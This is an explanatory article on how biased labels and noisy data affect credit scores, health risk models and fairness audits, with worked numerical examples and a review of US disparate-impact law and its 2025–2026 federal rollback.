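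### Two bias tests with opposite results

The last column of the table shows that the score is miscalibrated by race. Among people who scored 650, Black people were 14 percentage points more likely than white people to fall seriously behind on payments. The score therefore understated the difference in later delinquency. Bakker and colleagues estimate that taking account of race would widen the Black–white gap in scores from about 100 points to about 130.

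The other test compares the earlier scores of people who had the same later outcome. Among people who did not fall seriously behind between 2016 and 2020, Black people's 2016 scores were 70 points lower than white people's, and Hispanic people's were 39 points lower. Among those who did fall seriously behind, Black people's scores were 40 points lower than white people's. By this test, the score is biased against Black people.

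A small example shows how both results can hold at once. Suppose that a lender gives each person in two groups of 100 either a high or a low score:

| | Group A | Group B |
|---|---|---|
| High score | 80 people, 8 fall behind (10%) | 40 people, 8 fall behind (20%) |
| Low score | 20 people, 10 fall behind (50%) | 60 people, 36 fall behind (60%) |
| Had a high score, among people who kept up | 72 of 82 (88%) | 32 of 56 (57%) |

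At either score, people in group B fall behind more often. But those in group B who keep up are much less likely to have had a high score. Raising group B's scores to help its members would make the first discrepancy worse, and lowering them to match the delinquency rates would make the second worse. Kleinberg and colleagues proved that no imperfect score can eliminate both discrepancies when the groups' delinquency rates differ.

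Neither failure shows that the score's designers treated anyone unfairly. Random error can produce the first, just as it makes a fair admission test over-predict some students' grades. Blattner and Nelson found that scores were miscalibrated by group among mortgage applicants too. Their simulations reproduced the pattern with scores that contained random error but no bias, as long as the groups' true default risks differed.

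Still, people who pay their bills have a legitimate complaint. Bakker and colleagues looked at the 2012 credit scores of people who had no late payments between 1997 and 2020. At age 35, the Black people in this group averaged 773 and the white people 788. Horwich (2026), in *Why do some people pay loans on time?*, reports that the gap in such a group was more than 30 points at age 25. Since none of these people had paid late, the difference must come from other things in their files, such as how much of their credit limit they used or how old their accounts were.

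### Income, wealth and childhood

Some groups may make more late payments because they have less money. In the revised study, Bakker and colleagues calculated how much of the gap income could explain. Among people in their twenties, each additional percentile of income was associated with a 0.35-point lower chance of falling seriously behind. Black people's incomes were on average 16 percentiles lower than white people's. Multiplying the two figures gives about 5.5 points, or 15 percent of the 37-point gap in repayment.

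Allowing for changes in each person's income over five years raised this to 19 percent. Adding detailed wealth data, which were available for only about 7,200 people, raised it to 33 percent. Bakker and colleagues regard these figures as upper limits, because people with higher incomes also tend to have other advantages that help them repay. Even among people who earned over $100,000 every year, Black people were 22 percentage points more likely than white people to have fallen behind.

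Annual income can hide a shortage of cash in a particular month, though, and it doesn't show who else depends on a person's pay. In an online survey of 702 young adults, Black respondents were 11 percentage points more likely than white respondents to have missed a payment in the past year. The difference fell to 2 points after accounting for how much money they gave to friends and relatives, how often people asked them for help and how much they could borrow from people they knew. The survey is small, and frequent requests for money may just be a sign that the whole family is short of it. But the results suggest that some of the difference that income doesn't explain still has to do with money.

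Where people grow up also affects whether they fall behind on debt payments. Among white people from low-income families, 64 percent of those from Indianapolis had fallen seriously behind, compared with 33 percent of those from Brooklyn. To test whether the place itself was responsible, the researchers compared children whose families had made similar moves when the children were different ages. Each extra year in a county where the delinquency rate was 1 percentage point lower reduced the children's own rate in adulthood by about 0.02 points. Over a whole childhood, which the researchers take to last until 25, the reduction adds up to about half a point, so childhood exposure accounts for roughly half of the differences between hometowns.

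Families who move to better places early may differ from those who move late, but comparing siblings gave almost the same result. Moves before a child's birth showed no such effect. The evidence on race is less direct, and Bakker and colleagues call it suggestive. Black and white children who spent longer in places with smaller racial gaps in repayment later had a smaller repayment gap between them.

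The gap in late payments is still a real difference in people's present state. But where people grew up matters to anyone who wants to know how they would have repaid under fair conditions, because they did not choose it.

### Thin files and noisy scores

A score can be right about a group on average and still be bad at telling its members apart. Blattner and Nelson studied this problem among mortgage applicants, using credit files from 2009 to 2017, drawn from a panel of 50 million people, along with marketing and property data.

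Mortgage default can be observed only for applicants who got a mortgage, a problem known as selective labels. The researchers therefore looked at whether applicants fell 90 days behind on a credit card, car loan or home-equity loan in the two years after applying. More than 90 percent of applicants had at least one loan on file, whether or not they got the mortgage. Among those who got the mortgage, default on these other loans correlated closely with default on the mortgage.

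The score was noisier for minority and low-income applicants. On a standard measure of how well it ranked people by risk, it performed 7 percent worse for minority applicants than for others, and 9 percent worse for applicants in the lowest quarter of income than for those with higher incomes.

Blattner and Nelson considered two kinds of explanation for the difference in accuracy between groups. In what they call modelling bias, the credit files contain the necessary information but the model doesn't use it well, perhaps because it was trained mostly on white borrowers or because the law forbids using race. In data bias, the information isn't in the files. To tell these apart, they built their own models from 219 items in the credit files of 364,979 applicants. If modelling bias were the cause, training a separate model for each group, or giving the groups equal weight, should have narrowed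 the difference, but neither had any real effect.

Differences in applicants' credit files explained much more of the accuracy gap, accounting for 46 percent of it for minority applicants and 53 percent for low-income applicants. Among people with only one or two accounts, the score correctly ranked an applicant who later defaulted as riskier than one who didn't 72 percent of the time, compared with 85 percent among people with 10 to 14 accounts. Minority applicants were about twice as likely as others to have only one or two. Scores were also less informative for people who had defaulted before or had never had a mortgage.

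The rest of the gap was mostly among people with no past defaults. Blattner and Nelson wondered whether some of these borrowers had earlier trouble with lenders that don't report to the main bureaus, but adding payday loan records didn't help explain the gap. A first default may also be harder to predict for people with less stable incomes. If so, some of the noise doesn't come from flaws in the records.

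Noise can cost good borrowers a loan even if the lender isn't prejudiced. Suppose that a bank lends to anyone whose estimated risk of default is at most 8 percent, that the average applicant's risk is 12 percent, and that one applicant's file points to a risk of 4 percent. If the file's reliability is 0.8, Kelley's formula puts the risk at 5.6 percent and the bank lends. If the file is thin and its reliability is only 0.4, the estimate is 8.8 percent and the bank refuses. (If the average applicant were safe enough to get a loan, noise would have the opposite effect, and some risky people would get loans because the bank couldn't identify them.)

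In Blattner and Nelson's model of the mortgage market, making scores equally precise for everyone would cut the gaps in approval rates by up to half. Nearly half of the extra approvals for minority applicants would go to people whom lenders had wrongly refused. These estimates depend on assumptions about how risk and noise are distributed, so they are less certain than the measurements of accuracy.

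Albanesi and Vamossy, by contrast, argue that better models can help. Using the same kind of credit-file data as conventional scores, their machine-learning model ranked pairs of borrowers correctly about 91 percent of the time, compared with about 85 percent for a widely used score. They say it improved most for young, low-income and minority borrowers, partly because it put less weight on short credit histories and applications for new credit, which count heavily against those groups but predict default poorly. Their sample covers people with credit files in general, which may explain some of the disagreement. They also knew only people's postcodes, not their race, so their result for minority borrowers is weaker evidence than their result for overall accuracy.

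### Comparing default rates among borrowers

A long-standing test for lending discrimination compares default rates only among people who got loans. The economist Gary Becker supplied the reasoning in 1957. A lender that is prejudiced against a group will demand safer applicants from it, so borrowers from that group should default less often than other borrowers. If they default as often or more often, the lender appears, under this test, not to have discriminated.

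The trouble is that Becker's reasoning applies to the riskiest applicants a lender will accept, while the simple version of the test averages over everyone it accepts. Suppose that a bank lends to people in group A with a risk of up to 9 percent, but refuses anyone in group B with a risk above 6 percent. It makes 1,000 loans to each group:

| | Group A | Group B |
|---|---|---|
| Borrowers with a 2% risk | 800 | 300 |
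| Borrowers with a 6% risk | 0 | 700 |
| Borrowers with a 9% risk | 200 | 0 |
| Expected defaults | 34 | 48 |

The bank discriminates against group B, yet B's borrowers default more often, so the test would indicate no discrimination against B or even suggest that the bank favours B. This is again the problem of infra-marginality, because the average default rate includes borrowers who are far from the cut-off.

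A better comparison would use only borrowers who barely got a loan, but lenders' records don't identify them. Blattner and Nelson found some using the Community Reinvestment Act, under which regulators examine whether banks serve all parts of their communities. Banks lend more freely just before an examination, so the extra borrowers are people they would normally have turned down. According to Bakker and colleagues, this evidence showed no miscalibration of credit scores for marginal home loans, perhaps because mortgage lenders look at more than the score.

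Even the marginal comparison can be misleading if borrowers get different terms. If a bank charges one group a higher rate, more people in that group will struggle to pay, and their extra defaults will make the bank look lenient towards them.

### When lenders don't know borrowers' race

All these tests require knowing each borrower's group, which US lenders often don't know. According to *How Proxy Race Distorts Regression-Based Fairness Audits* (Xin, Hooker and Huang, 2026), federal rules generally bar lenders from recording applicants' race, except for mortgages, where they must record it. Auditors therefore guess it from names and addresses, as regulators did in a series of car loan cases that began with Ally Bank in 2013.

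The usual method of estimating race starts with the share of people with a given surname who belong to each race. It multiplies each share by the fraction of that race's national population that lives in the person's area, then scales the results to add up to 100 percent. Suppose half the people with a surname are Black and half are white, and an area is home to 1 in 10,000 of the country's Black people and 3 in 10,000 of its white people. Someone there with that surname has a 25 percent chance of being Black, and an auditor who assigns everyone to their most likely group will record that person as white.

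Xin and colleagues tested a version that also uses first names, on 1.85 million North Carolina voters who had stated their race. It labelled 65 percent of Black voters correctly and 32 percent as white. It labelled 7 percent of white voters as Black. The paper reports an accuracy of 73.9 percent for Black voters, but that figure is the share of people labelled Black who were Black.

Suppose that all borrowers are Black or white, and that 30 percent of Black borrowers and 20 percent of white borrowers default. With the numbers from North Carolina, about 77 percent of the people labelled Black would be Black, as would 11 percent of those labelled white. If mislabelled people default at the same rate as others of their race, the auditor will find default rates of 27.7 and 21.1 percent, a gap of 6.6 points instead of 10.

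But mislabelled people may not be typical, because the errors depend on where people live. The method is more likely to correctly label Black people who live in mostly Black areas, which may also be poorer. Suppose the Black borrowers it labels correctly default at 35 percent and those it labels white default at 20 percent. The true rate for Black borrowers is still 30 percent, but the measured gap is 11.6 points, larger than the true gap.

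Xin and colleagues found both effects in car-insurance prices. Black voters faced premiums $2.66 a month higher than white voters did when race was self-reported. Mixing the groups through wrong guesses about race would by itself have reduced the gap to $1.71, but the gap measured with guessed race was $3.42. The premiums were averages for a standard driver and varied only with postcode, age and sex, so location probably affected them more than it affects default.

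The company behind VantageScore reported in 2022 that its credit score was not racially biased, using the racial make-up of postcodes in place of individuals' race. Bakker and colleagues reproduced that result and found that it was mainly due to the use of postcodes. When they used self-reported race, there was a clear gap in delinquency between racial groups with equal scores. Blattner and Nelson also estimated race, using names and addresses, so the true difference in accuracy between minority and other applicants could be larger or smaller than the 7 percent they found.

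### How much of the gap is real

By age 30, 73 percent of Black people but only 36 percent of white people had been seriously late on a payment. Most of this gap looks like a real difference in whether people paid their bills on time, not a result of unequal recording. If the true rates were equal and the files contained no false entries, the records would have to miss at least half of the white people who fell seriously behind. Nothing in the evidence suggests an error that large, and the findings on forbearance suggest an error in the opposite direction.

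Loan terms can't explain much of it either, because most early repayment trouble involves debts whose prices aren't set individually. The most common problem is unpaid phone, television and energy bills, which average about $984 among people who have any. Companies generally offer all customers the same terms for these services, and the government sets the terms of most student loans. By contrast, only about 10 percent of Black 30-year-olds had fallen seriously behind on a car loan, and almost none on a mortgage.

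Loan terms could matter more later in life. In survey data analysed by Bakker and colleagues, Black borrowers paid 2.33 percentage points more interest on car loans than white borrowers with similar incomes, and 0.66 points more on mortgages. Some of that difference reflects Black borrowers' lower credit scores, and some may be discrimination. A young person who misses a few phone bills may pay more interest on a car loan at 30 and be more likely to default as a result. Bakker and colleagues couldn't see the terms of people's loans and leave the effect of scores on repayment to future work, so we don't know how much of the gap at 40 or 50 arises this way.

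Credit scores predict whether someone will make any late payment, but a person who neglects a $100 phone bill may still take great care to pay the mortgage. The gap between groups in late payments could therefore be larger than the gap in how reliably they would repay a particular loan.

Noise in credit scores can lead a lender to turn down a reliable person with a short credit history, though it can't create a 100-point difference in average scores. Blattner and Nelson estimate that noise may account for up to half of the gap in mortgage approvals. A lender could reduce that part of the gap by collecting better information about people with little credit history, even if the difference in average default rates stayed the same.

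## Methods that can tell the explanations apart

Records alone are consistent with both explanations, so every method for telling them apart must add another measurement or an assumption about how the records came about.

### Measuring the same people again

The most direct method is to find a second measure of the construct whose errors have different causes, and to compare the groups on it among people with the same score. Blood tests served as the second measure for the health score trained on costs. One is occasionally available in policing too. *Risk scores, label bias, and everything but the kitchen sink* cites research that used mobile phone movements to estimate how much people sped in different neighbourhoods. The research found that, even after accounting for actual speeding, police issued tickets at different rates in different neighbourhoods, which ticket records alone could not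 have shown.

If two measures of the same thing show the same gap between groups, the gap is more likely to be real, but only if the measures don't share a source of error. For example, medical costs and diagnosed conditions both depend on seeing a doctor. *Detecting, Characterizing, and Mitigating Implicit and Explicit Racial Biases in Health Care* found that high-risk Black and white patients differed on its bias measure when the label was cost, but not when it was the number of chronic conditions. That result doesn't show that doctors diagnose those conditions equally well in both groups.

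An auditor who distrusts the existing measures can re-measure a random sample with a more accurate method. For example, the US National Health and Nutrition Examination Survey asks people whether they have a diabetes diagnosis and also measures their blood sugar. *Hierarchical Bayesian Models to Mitigate Systematic Disparities in Prediction with Proxy Outcomes* (Mikhaeil, Gelman and Greengard, 2024) cites an estimate that 29 percent of American diabetics without health insurance are undiagnosed, compared with 16 percent of those with insurance. Suppose that 8.4 percent of insured people and 7.1 percent of uninsured people have a diagnosis. Dividing these rates by the shares of diabetics who are diagnosed (0.84 and 0.71) gives a true rate of 10 percent in both groups, so missed diagnoses account for the whole recorded gap.

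The sample must include people whom the records count as negative, because re-testing only diagnosed patients would reveal false diagnoses but not missed ones. The method assumes that the better measure works equally well in both groups and that the people who agree to be re-tested are typical. It is often expensive, but even a sample too small to train a model on can show which of two existing models predicts the construct better.

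### Combining several imperfect measures

When no single measure is good enough, researchers can combine several in a latent-variable model. The model treats the construct as an unobserved quantity that influences all the measures, and estimates it from what they have in common.

Boeschoten, van Kesteren and colleagues (2020), in *Fair inference on error-prone outcomes*, tried this on the patient records that Obermeyer and colleagues had released. They used eight indicators of health: total costs, avoidable costs, the number of active chronic conditions, and measures of blood pressure, diabetes, anaemia, kidney function and cholesterol. They first tried to correct the cost-based score by predicting costs as if all patients were of the same race, but Black patients still had more chronic conditions than white patients with the same score. When they predicted latent health instead, most of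 that difference disappeared.

This supports the view that the cost label was at fault, though the check wasn't independent, since the number of chronic conditions was itself one of the eight indicators. In a further model, costs were 21.9 percent higher for white patients than for Black patients with the same latent health. (A note to the paper's table implies the opposite direction, but this reading agrees with what Obermeyer and colleagues found.)

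The method's main weakness is visible in the equation for each indicator:

gap in the indicator = loading × gap in the construct + bias in the indicator

The loading is how strongly the indicator responds to the construct, and researchers can estimate it from correlations within each group. Eight indicators give eight equations but nine unknowns (the eight biases and the true gap), so researchers have to make a further assumption, such as that one indicator is unbiased. Boeschoten and colleagues tested the indicators one at a time, treating the other seven as unbiased.

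Suppose three indicators, each with a loading of 1, show gaps of 0.5, 0.5 and 0.1. The true gap may be 0.5, with the third indicator understating it, or 0.1, with the first two overstating it. The model also assumes that the indicators are unrelated among equally healthy people. If that assumption fails, most of the indicators can be wrong together. For example, patients who rarely see a doctor have both low costs and few diagnoses, whatever their health, so the model will overestimate how healthy they are.

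In *Measurement Modeling of Predictors and Outcomes in Algorithmic Fairness*, Kraus and Kern compared two ways of handling groups in measurement models. One applies the same equations to everyone, so a gap in the indicators becomes a gap in the construct. The other estimates separate equations for each group, which removes the average difference between groups. If group A averages 60 on every indicator and group B averages 50, the first approach gives a 10-point gap and the second gives none.

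In their simulations, preserving the difference in costs between groups worked better than removing it. Equalising costs before using them to predict health made the scores miscalibrated, and more so as the difference grew. When one group made up only about 15 percent of the sample, its predictions worsened most. In the patient records used by Obermeyer and colleagues, the choice hardly mattered. The average squared error for Black patients was 1.005 with the difference preserved and 1.008 with it removed. Even with the difference preserved, Black and white patients with the same score still differed in blood sugar, blood pressure and anaemia.

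The simulation's result follows largely from its design. Kraus and Kern gave the simulated groups a real difference in costs that affected health, so removing it was bound to lose information. If biased recording had caused the whole difference, removing it would have been right. Model fit doesn't show which approach is correct either, because both cost models fitted the patient records about equally well. An auditor therefore has to know whether the difference is real before choosing between the models.

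### Inputs that make predictions worse

Zanger-Tishler, Nyarko and Goel proved in *Risk scores, label bias, and everything but the kitchen sink* that when a label is biased, adding an input to a model can improve its predictions of the label while making its predictions of the construct worse. Developers often give a model every input they have, on the theory that extra information can't hurt.

Their main example is neighbourhood. Suppose that people in two neighbourhoods commit an average of 6 offences a year, but police make an arrest for 40 percent of offences in one and 20 percent in the other. Suppose also that a person's offending next year tends to be halfway between this year's level and the average. Here are two people with the same arrest record:

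| | Heavily policed neighbourhood | Lightly policed neighbourhood |
|---|---|---|
| Arrests this year | 2 | 2 |
| Offences this year (estimated) | 5 | 10 |
| Expected offences next year | 5.5 | 8 |
| Expected arrests next year | 2.2 | 1.6 |

A model that uses neighbourhood will correctly predict more arrests for the first person. But the second person is likely to commit more offences, so anyone who reads the score as a measure of offending will rank the two in the wrong order. A model without neighbourhood would give them the same score, which is a smaller error.

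The general result compares people who are alike on all the other inputs. Adding an input changes the average squared error in predicting the construct by

V − 2C

where V is how much the new input makes predictions vary among such people, and C is the covariance between those predictions and the construct. V is never negative, so the input does harm whenever C is zero or negative, provided that it changes the predictions at all. It helps only if C is more than half of V. For a linear model with one added input, this gives a simple sign condition: leave the input out if, among otherwise similar people, it is positively related to the label and negatively related to the construct, or the reverse. If the label differs from the construct only by independent random noise, the same researchers show that extra inputs do no harm on average.

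They also tested the idea on the health-cost data. One model predicted costs from 150 inputs, including past costs and demographics, and another used only the 128 inputs about current health. The smaller model identified more of the patients who went on to have at least three chronic diseases. It also selected more Black patients, regardless of how many places were available.

The sign condition is hard to apply to arrests because an auditor can calculate from arrest data how neighbourhood relates to arrests, but not how it relates to offending. Using data on 25,918 felony arrests with simulated reoffending, Zanger-Tishler and colleagues found that leaving out location helped if people arrested in heavily policed areas were less likely to reoffend than similar people elsewhere, and including it helped if they were sufficiently more likely to reoffend.

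Mikhaeil and colleagues propose modelling the link between the construct and the label, which is a less crude remedy than dropping an input. Their diabetes model assumes that everyone has an unobserved level of severity. People have diabetes if their severity passes one threshold, but are diagnosed only if it passes a higher one. The diagnosis threshold is higher still for people without insurance. The researchers set the thresholds using the outside estimates of undiagnosed diabetes.

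Ordinary models trained on diagnoses understated everyone's risk. Including insurance status made their predictions worse, particularly for uninsured people, as expected from the sign condition. The threshold model also used insurance status, but its predictions came close to those of a model trained on people's true diabetes status. An input that makes an ordinary model less accurate can therefore be useful in a model that accounts for the input's effect on the label.

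The threshold model still needs re-measurement, because estimates of undiagnosed diabetes depend on someone having tested people without a diagnosis. Without such evidence, the results depend on the researchers' assumptions. Mikhaeil and colleagues tested a similar model in a simulation of crime and arrests. When they gave it nearly correct values for the links between neighbourhood, offending and arrest, it predicted offending almost as well as a model trained on the true offences. Its errors again varied by neighbourhood when they gave it a wrong value for the link between neighbourhood and offending. They recommend trying a range of values to see how much the predictions change.

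### When imposing parity restores accuracy

Cofone and Khern-am-nuai argued that a fairness rule can bring a model closer to the truth when its label is biased. Blum and Stangl (2019), in *Recovering from Biased Data*, worked out when this happens for equal opportunity, the half of equalised odds that requires equal true positive rates. They proved that a model trained under this rule on biased data will find the most accurate classifier for the true labels if:

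- the groups have equal base rates, and the best classifier selects the same share of each group and is wrong equally often in both
- only one group's data are biased, because some people are missing or some qualified people have the wrong label
- these faults occur at random among people with the same true label
- the other group is large enough, and the outcome predictable enough, to keep the model on course.

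The proof also assumes unlimited data. When the only fault is mislabelling, the last condition becomes

(1 − r)(1 − 2η) + r[(1 − η)(1 − 2ν) − η] > 0

where r is the affected group's share of the population, η is the best classifier's error rate and ν is the share of the group's qualified people whom the data label as unqualified. If the group is a quarter of the population, the error rate is 20 percent and half of the labels for qualified people are wrong, the left side is 0.40 and the method works. If the group is half the population, the error rate is 30 percent and 90 percent of those labels are wrong, it is −0.23. The model then makes fewer apparent errors by rejecting everyone in both groups.

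To see why the rule helps, suppose that each group has 100 qualified people and the best classifier accepts 80 of them. If half of the qualified people in group B, chosen at random, are wrongly recorded as unqualified, 50 are still recorded as qualified, and the classifier accepts about 40 of those. Its recorded true positive rate is still about 80 percent in both groups, so it satisfies the rule. But the other 40 or so qualified people it accepts in group B now count as false positives, so it fails equalised odds.

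| Method | Qualified people missing from the data | Qualified people mislabelled | Both kinds of fault |
|---|---|---|---|
| Equal opportunity | Works | Works | Works |
| Equalised odds | Works | Fails | Fails |
| Reweighting the data to match recorded base rates | Works | Works | Fails |

Equal opportunity and equalised odds work only within the limits above. Reweighting can fail because two faults in the data may offset each other. Suppose that group B has 300 unqualified and 100 qualified people, but two thirds of the unqualified people are missing from the data and half of the qualified people are wrongly labelled unqualified. The data will contain 200 people, 50 of them labelled qualified. This is a quarter, the same as the true proportion, so there appears to be nothing to correct.

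Blum and Stangl also reject demographic parity, but their counterexample involves people missing from the data. If wrong labels were the data's only fault, the best classifier would still satisfy demographic parity, since they assume that this classifier selects equal shares of both groups.

Like the simulation of equalised odds described earlier, this result is useful only to someone who already has good evidence that the groups have equal base rates.

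In *Social Bias Meets Data Bias*, Liao and Naghizadeh don't assume equal base rates, but they ask the more modest question of whether decisions that satisfy a fairness rule on faulty data also satisfy it on the true data.

| Fault in the data | Rules that still hold | Rules that generally fail |
|---|---|---|
| Qualified people in the disadvantaged group labelled unqualified | Demographic parity, equal true positive rates | Equal false positive rates |
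| Unqualified people in the advantaged group labelled qualified | Demographic parity, equal false positive rates | Equal true positive rates |
| Inputs that make the disadvantaged group look less qualified | Usually none | All three |

Either kind of labelling fault can therefore break equalised odds. Decisions can also get worse while a fairness rule is satisfied. For example, with the first kind of fault, a lender that follows demographic parity sets its thresholds too high for both groups and rejects good borrowers from both.

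Using no fairness rule may be worse still. Liao and Naghizadeh artificially lowered the recorded repayment rates of Black borrowers in credit-score data. Even at fairly low levels of bias, a lender that maximised its expected profit would have refused every Black applicant, while all the fairness rules prevented this. In two other datasets, models trained on biased labels were sometimes more accurate on the true labels with a fairness rule than without one.

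In *Understanding Algorithmic Discrimination in Health Economics Through the Lens of Measurement Errors*, Basu, Hammarlund and colleagues conclude that imposing another rule, equalised odds, may increase discrimination when the outcome is mismeasured. In the earlier example, 40 people in each of two groups need care, but the records miss half of those in group B. If each group has 100 people, a model that flagged exactly the people in need would have a recorded false positive rate of zero in A and 25 percent in B (20 of the 80 people with no recorded need). To satisfy equalised odds while still finding every recorded case, it could stop flagging the 20 people in B whose need the records missed, or flag 15 healthy people in A. Either change would make a correct model less accurate, and the first would deny care to 20 people who need it.

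### Gaps measured with faulty labels

Faulty labels affect the audit as well as the model. Suppose a model is correct for 90 percent of younger patients and 90 percent of older ones, but the labels used to test it are wrong, at random, for 5 percent of the younger patients and 20 percent of the older ones. Its measured accuracy will be 86 percent for the younger patients and 74 percent for the older ones. *The path toward equal performance in medical machine learning* (2023) warns of this effect and cites research on chest X-ray datasets in which labels were least reliable for the oldest patients.

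In *Towards Fairness under Label Bias in Image Segmentation*, Parikh, Frank and colleagues (2026) measured how misleading such gaps can be. Segmentation models learn from hand-drawn outlines to mark which parts of an image belong to an object. The researchers took 30,000 images of faces and shrank the outlines for some of the women but none of the men. They scored each model by how well its outlines overlapped with the altered outlines and with the originals.

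When half of the women's outlines were altered, the gap between men and women measured with the faulty labels was 11.4 percentage points, while the true gap was 5.5. When three quarters were altered, the measured gap fell to 10.0 while the true gap rose to 17.0. An auditor who saw only the faulty labels would have thought the model was becoming fairer. Training the model under demographic parity or equalised odds with half the outlines altered left the true gap almost unchanged, at 5.6 or 5.7 points.

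Parikh and colleagues also tried to detect the fault without using the original outlines. They trained models on part of the data, applied them to the rest, and counted the places where a model's confident prediction differed from the label. For men, this suspected error rate stayed around 3 percent. For women, it rose from 3.1 percent when no outlines were altered to 9.3 percent when a quarter were and 15.0 percent when half were. The method also correctly indicated that the outlines were too small.

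When all the women's outlines were too small, however, the signal weakened, because the models had learned to draw small outlines for women. The method relies on some labels being right, so it can detect inconsistent bias better than uniform bias. A high suspected error rate can also have causes other than wrong labels. In photographs of skin lesions, the rate was 27.2 percent for darker skin and 13.9 percent for lighter skin before the researchers altered anything. The difference could reflect harder images as well as worse labels.

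### A worked audit

Suppose a health system trains a model on recorded diagnoses to find people likely to have diabetes. The records show diabetes in 12 percent of group A and 8 percent of group B, so the model flags more people in group A. An auditor wants to know whether the 4-point gap reflects a true difference in how common diabetes is in the two groups.

The auditor first checks how the label was produced. *Tackling algorithmic bias and promoting transparency in health datasets* (2024) recommends that a dataset's documentation explain who chose each label and how they generated it, and identify labels that rely on individual discretion or on proxies. Here, a diagnosis requires a doctor's visit, and people in group B make fewer visits. Some of their illnesses may therefore have gone undiagnosed, but they may also make fewer visits because they are healthier.

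The next check is whether the model fits its label in each group. If 10 percent of the people with a score of 10 percent in each group have a recorded diagnosis, the model fits at that score. If the figures are 10 percent in group A and 7 percent in group B, the model overstates group B's recorded risk, and the developer needs to correct this whether or not the label is accurate.

The auditor then draws a random sample of 1,000 people without a diagnosis from each group and tests their blood sugar. A smaller sample of diagnosed people shows whether the existing diagnoses are correct, and suppose that they all are. Each group's true rate is then its recorded rate plus the missed cases. If 23 of the 1,000 people tested in group A have diabetes, for example, its true rate is 12 + (88 × 0.023), or 14.0 percent. What the gap means depends on the result in group B:

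| Undiagnosed cases per 1,000 tested, A | Undiagnosed cases per 1,000 tested, B | True rate, A | True rate, B | Explanation favoured |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 23 | 14 | 14.0% | 9.3% | A real difference |
| 23 | 37 | 14.0% | 11.4% | Partly real, partly missed diagnoses |
| 23 | 65 | 14.0% | 14.0% | Missed diagnoses only |
| 23 | 90 | 14.0% | 16.3% | A real difference in the opposite direction |

With samples of this size, the margin of error on the gap is between 1 and 2 percentage points. That is small enough to distinguish the first row from the third, but a larger sample would be needed to tell how much of the gap in the second row is real.

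Developers can use the same blood tests to correct the model. In the third row, if doctors miss the same share of cases at every score within each group, a score of 10 percent corresponds to a risk of about 12 percent in group A and 17 percent in group B. The auditor can also check the sign condition for an input such as the number of past visits. If, among otherwise similar people, more visits go with more diagnoses but not with more diabetes, the developer should drop that input or model its effect on diagnosis.

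Refusals could make the test results much less informative. Suppose that only 600 of the 1,000 people in group B agree to a test, and 39 of them have diabetes, the same 6.5 percent as in the third row. If the rate among the 400 who refused could be anywhere from 1 to 12 percent, group B's true rate could be anywhere from 12 to 16 percent, so either group could have the higher true rate. A blood test that read too high or too low in one group would cause a similar problem, and a larger sample wouldn't fix it.

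An auditor of a score based on arrests can carry out the first two steps but not the third, because no test shows whether someone without an arrest has committed a crime. The best substitute is survey evidence on how often offences lead to arrest in each group. Based on that evidence, a gap of 12 percent for Black Americans to 8 percent for white Americans would probably be at least partly real for violent crime, but unequal enforcement could explain the whole gap for drug offences.

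## What the law infers from a disparity

Courts have to decide cases even when nobody has checked a label against a better measure, so American discrimination law has rules about who must produce the evidence. Under the doctrine of disparate impact, an employer can be liable for a practice that applies the same rule to everyone but disadvantages one group, even if nobody intended it to. A plaintiff can start such a case by showing a gap in outcomes, but needs more than the gap to win.

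### The burden of proof

The doctrine goes back to the Supreme Court's 1971 decision in Griggs v. Duke Power. A North Carolina power company required a high-school diploma and passing scores on two aptitude tests for its better jobs. In the 1960 census, 34 percent of the state's white men had finished high school, compared with 12 percent of its Black men. The gap was real, but the company still lost because it couldn't show that the diploma or the tests were related to job performance, and white employees without diplomas were already doing the jobs satisfactorily.

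Congress wrote the doctrine into Title VII, the main federal law on employment discrimination, in 1991. A case now has three steps:

1. The worker shows that a particular practice causes a disparity.
2. The employer can defend the practice by proving that it is job-related and consistent with business necessity.
3. If the employer succeeds, the worker can still win by showing that a less discriminatory alternative would serve the employer's purpose and that the employer refuses to adopt it.

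Suppose that 60 percent of white applicants and 42 percent of Black applicants pass a call centre's hiring test. The Black pass rate is 70 percent of the white pass rate, and federal guidelines from 1978 treat anything under 80 percent as a rough sign of adverse impact. The employer then shows that people with higher scores resolve more calls. But the applicants find another test that predicts resolved calls equally well, and 58 percent of white applicants and 52 percent of Black applicants pass it. If the employer refuses to switch, it will probably lose the case.

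A court can go through these steps without deciding whether the original gap was a measurement error or a true difference. The presumption determines who has to bring evidence, but doesn't make either explanation more likely. A true difference also doesn't protect the employer if what was measured didn't matter for the job, as in Duke Power's case.

The strength of the employer's defence depends on how accurately it measures job performance. If supervisors give Black workers lower ratings for the same work, a test that predicts those ratings will look job-related. Under the 1978 Uniform Guidelines on Employee Selection Procedures, employers should examine their performance measures for bias, particularly when groups differ significantly on them.

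The 1991 law also forbids employers to adjust test scores or use different cut-offs by race or sex, even to close a gap. They can instead change what they measure, much as Obermeyer and colleagues did when they replaced the cost of care with a measure of illness.

A gap in scores is not enough reason for an employer to throw out a test. New Haven, Connecticut, discarded the results of a promotion exam for firefighters because white candidates had done better than Black and Hispanic candidates. In Ricci v. DeStefano (2009), the Supreme Court ruled against the city. The city needed strong evidence that the exam was not job-related, or that the city had turned down an equally valid and less discriminatory alternative, and the statistics alone were not enough.

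### The federal retreat from disparate impact

In April 2025 President Trump ordered federal agencies to deprioritise enforcing disparate-impact rules. In the order, he objected that the doctrine creates a nearly insurmountable presumption of discrimination and pushes employers to balance their workforces by race. The first objection overstates the law, because employers can rebut the presumption. The second is more plausible, because an employer may find it cheaper to meet racial targets in hiring than to pay for a validation study and defend its test in court.

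The order can't repeal Title VII, so workers can still sue. But it has changed what the government does. According to a letter from the Democratic congressman Bobby Scott, the Equal Employment Opportunity Commission (EEOC) announced in September 2025 that it would end its disparate-impact investigations. The law firm Ogletree Deakins reported that the EEOC also planned to rescind the Uniform Guidelines. The EEOC's agenda projected final action in November 2026, effective in January 2027. Rescinding them would leave the three steps in place but remove the standard instructions for carrying out the second, including the advice to check performance measures for bias.

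The Justice Department has gone further, in an opinion that treats selection procedures as "presumptively job-related", according to Husch Blackwell's *EEOC Rescinds 40-Year-Old Guidance*. Former agency leaders object that this changes who usually bears the burden of proof. They seem to be right about the statute, since Congress put the burden of proving job-relatedness on the employer. Presuming that a test is valid also has no better basis in evidence than presuming that it is biased.

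On 22 April 2026 the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau (CFPB) removed the "effects test", another name for disparate impact, from the regulation that implements the Equal Credit Opportunity Act, and the change is already in force. Venable's *CFPB Makes Significant Changes to Regulation B* (2026) notes that the bureau had already stopped using the test in supervision and enforcement, and was instead looking for direct evidence of intentional discrimination. Such evidence would rarely reveal a faulty label, because a lender can adopt one without intending to harm anyone.

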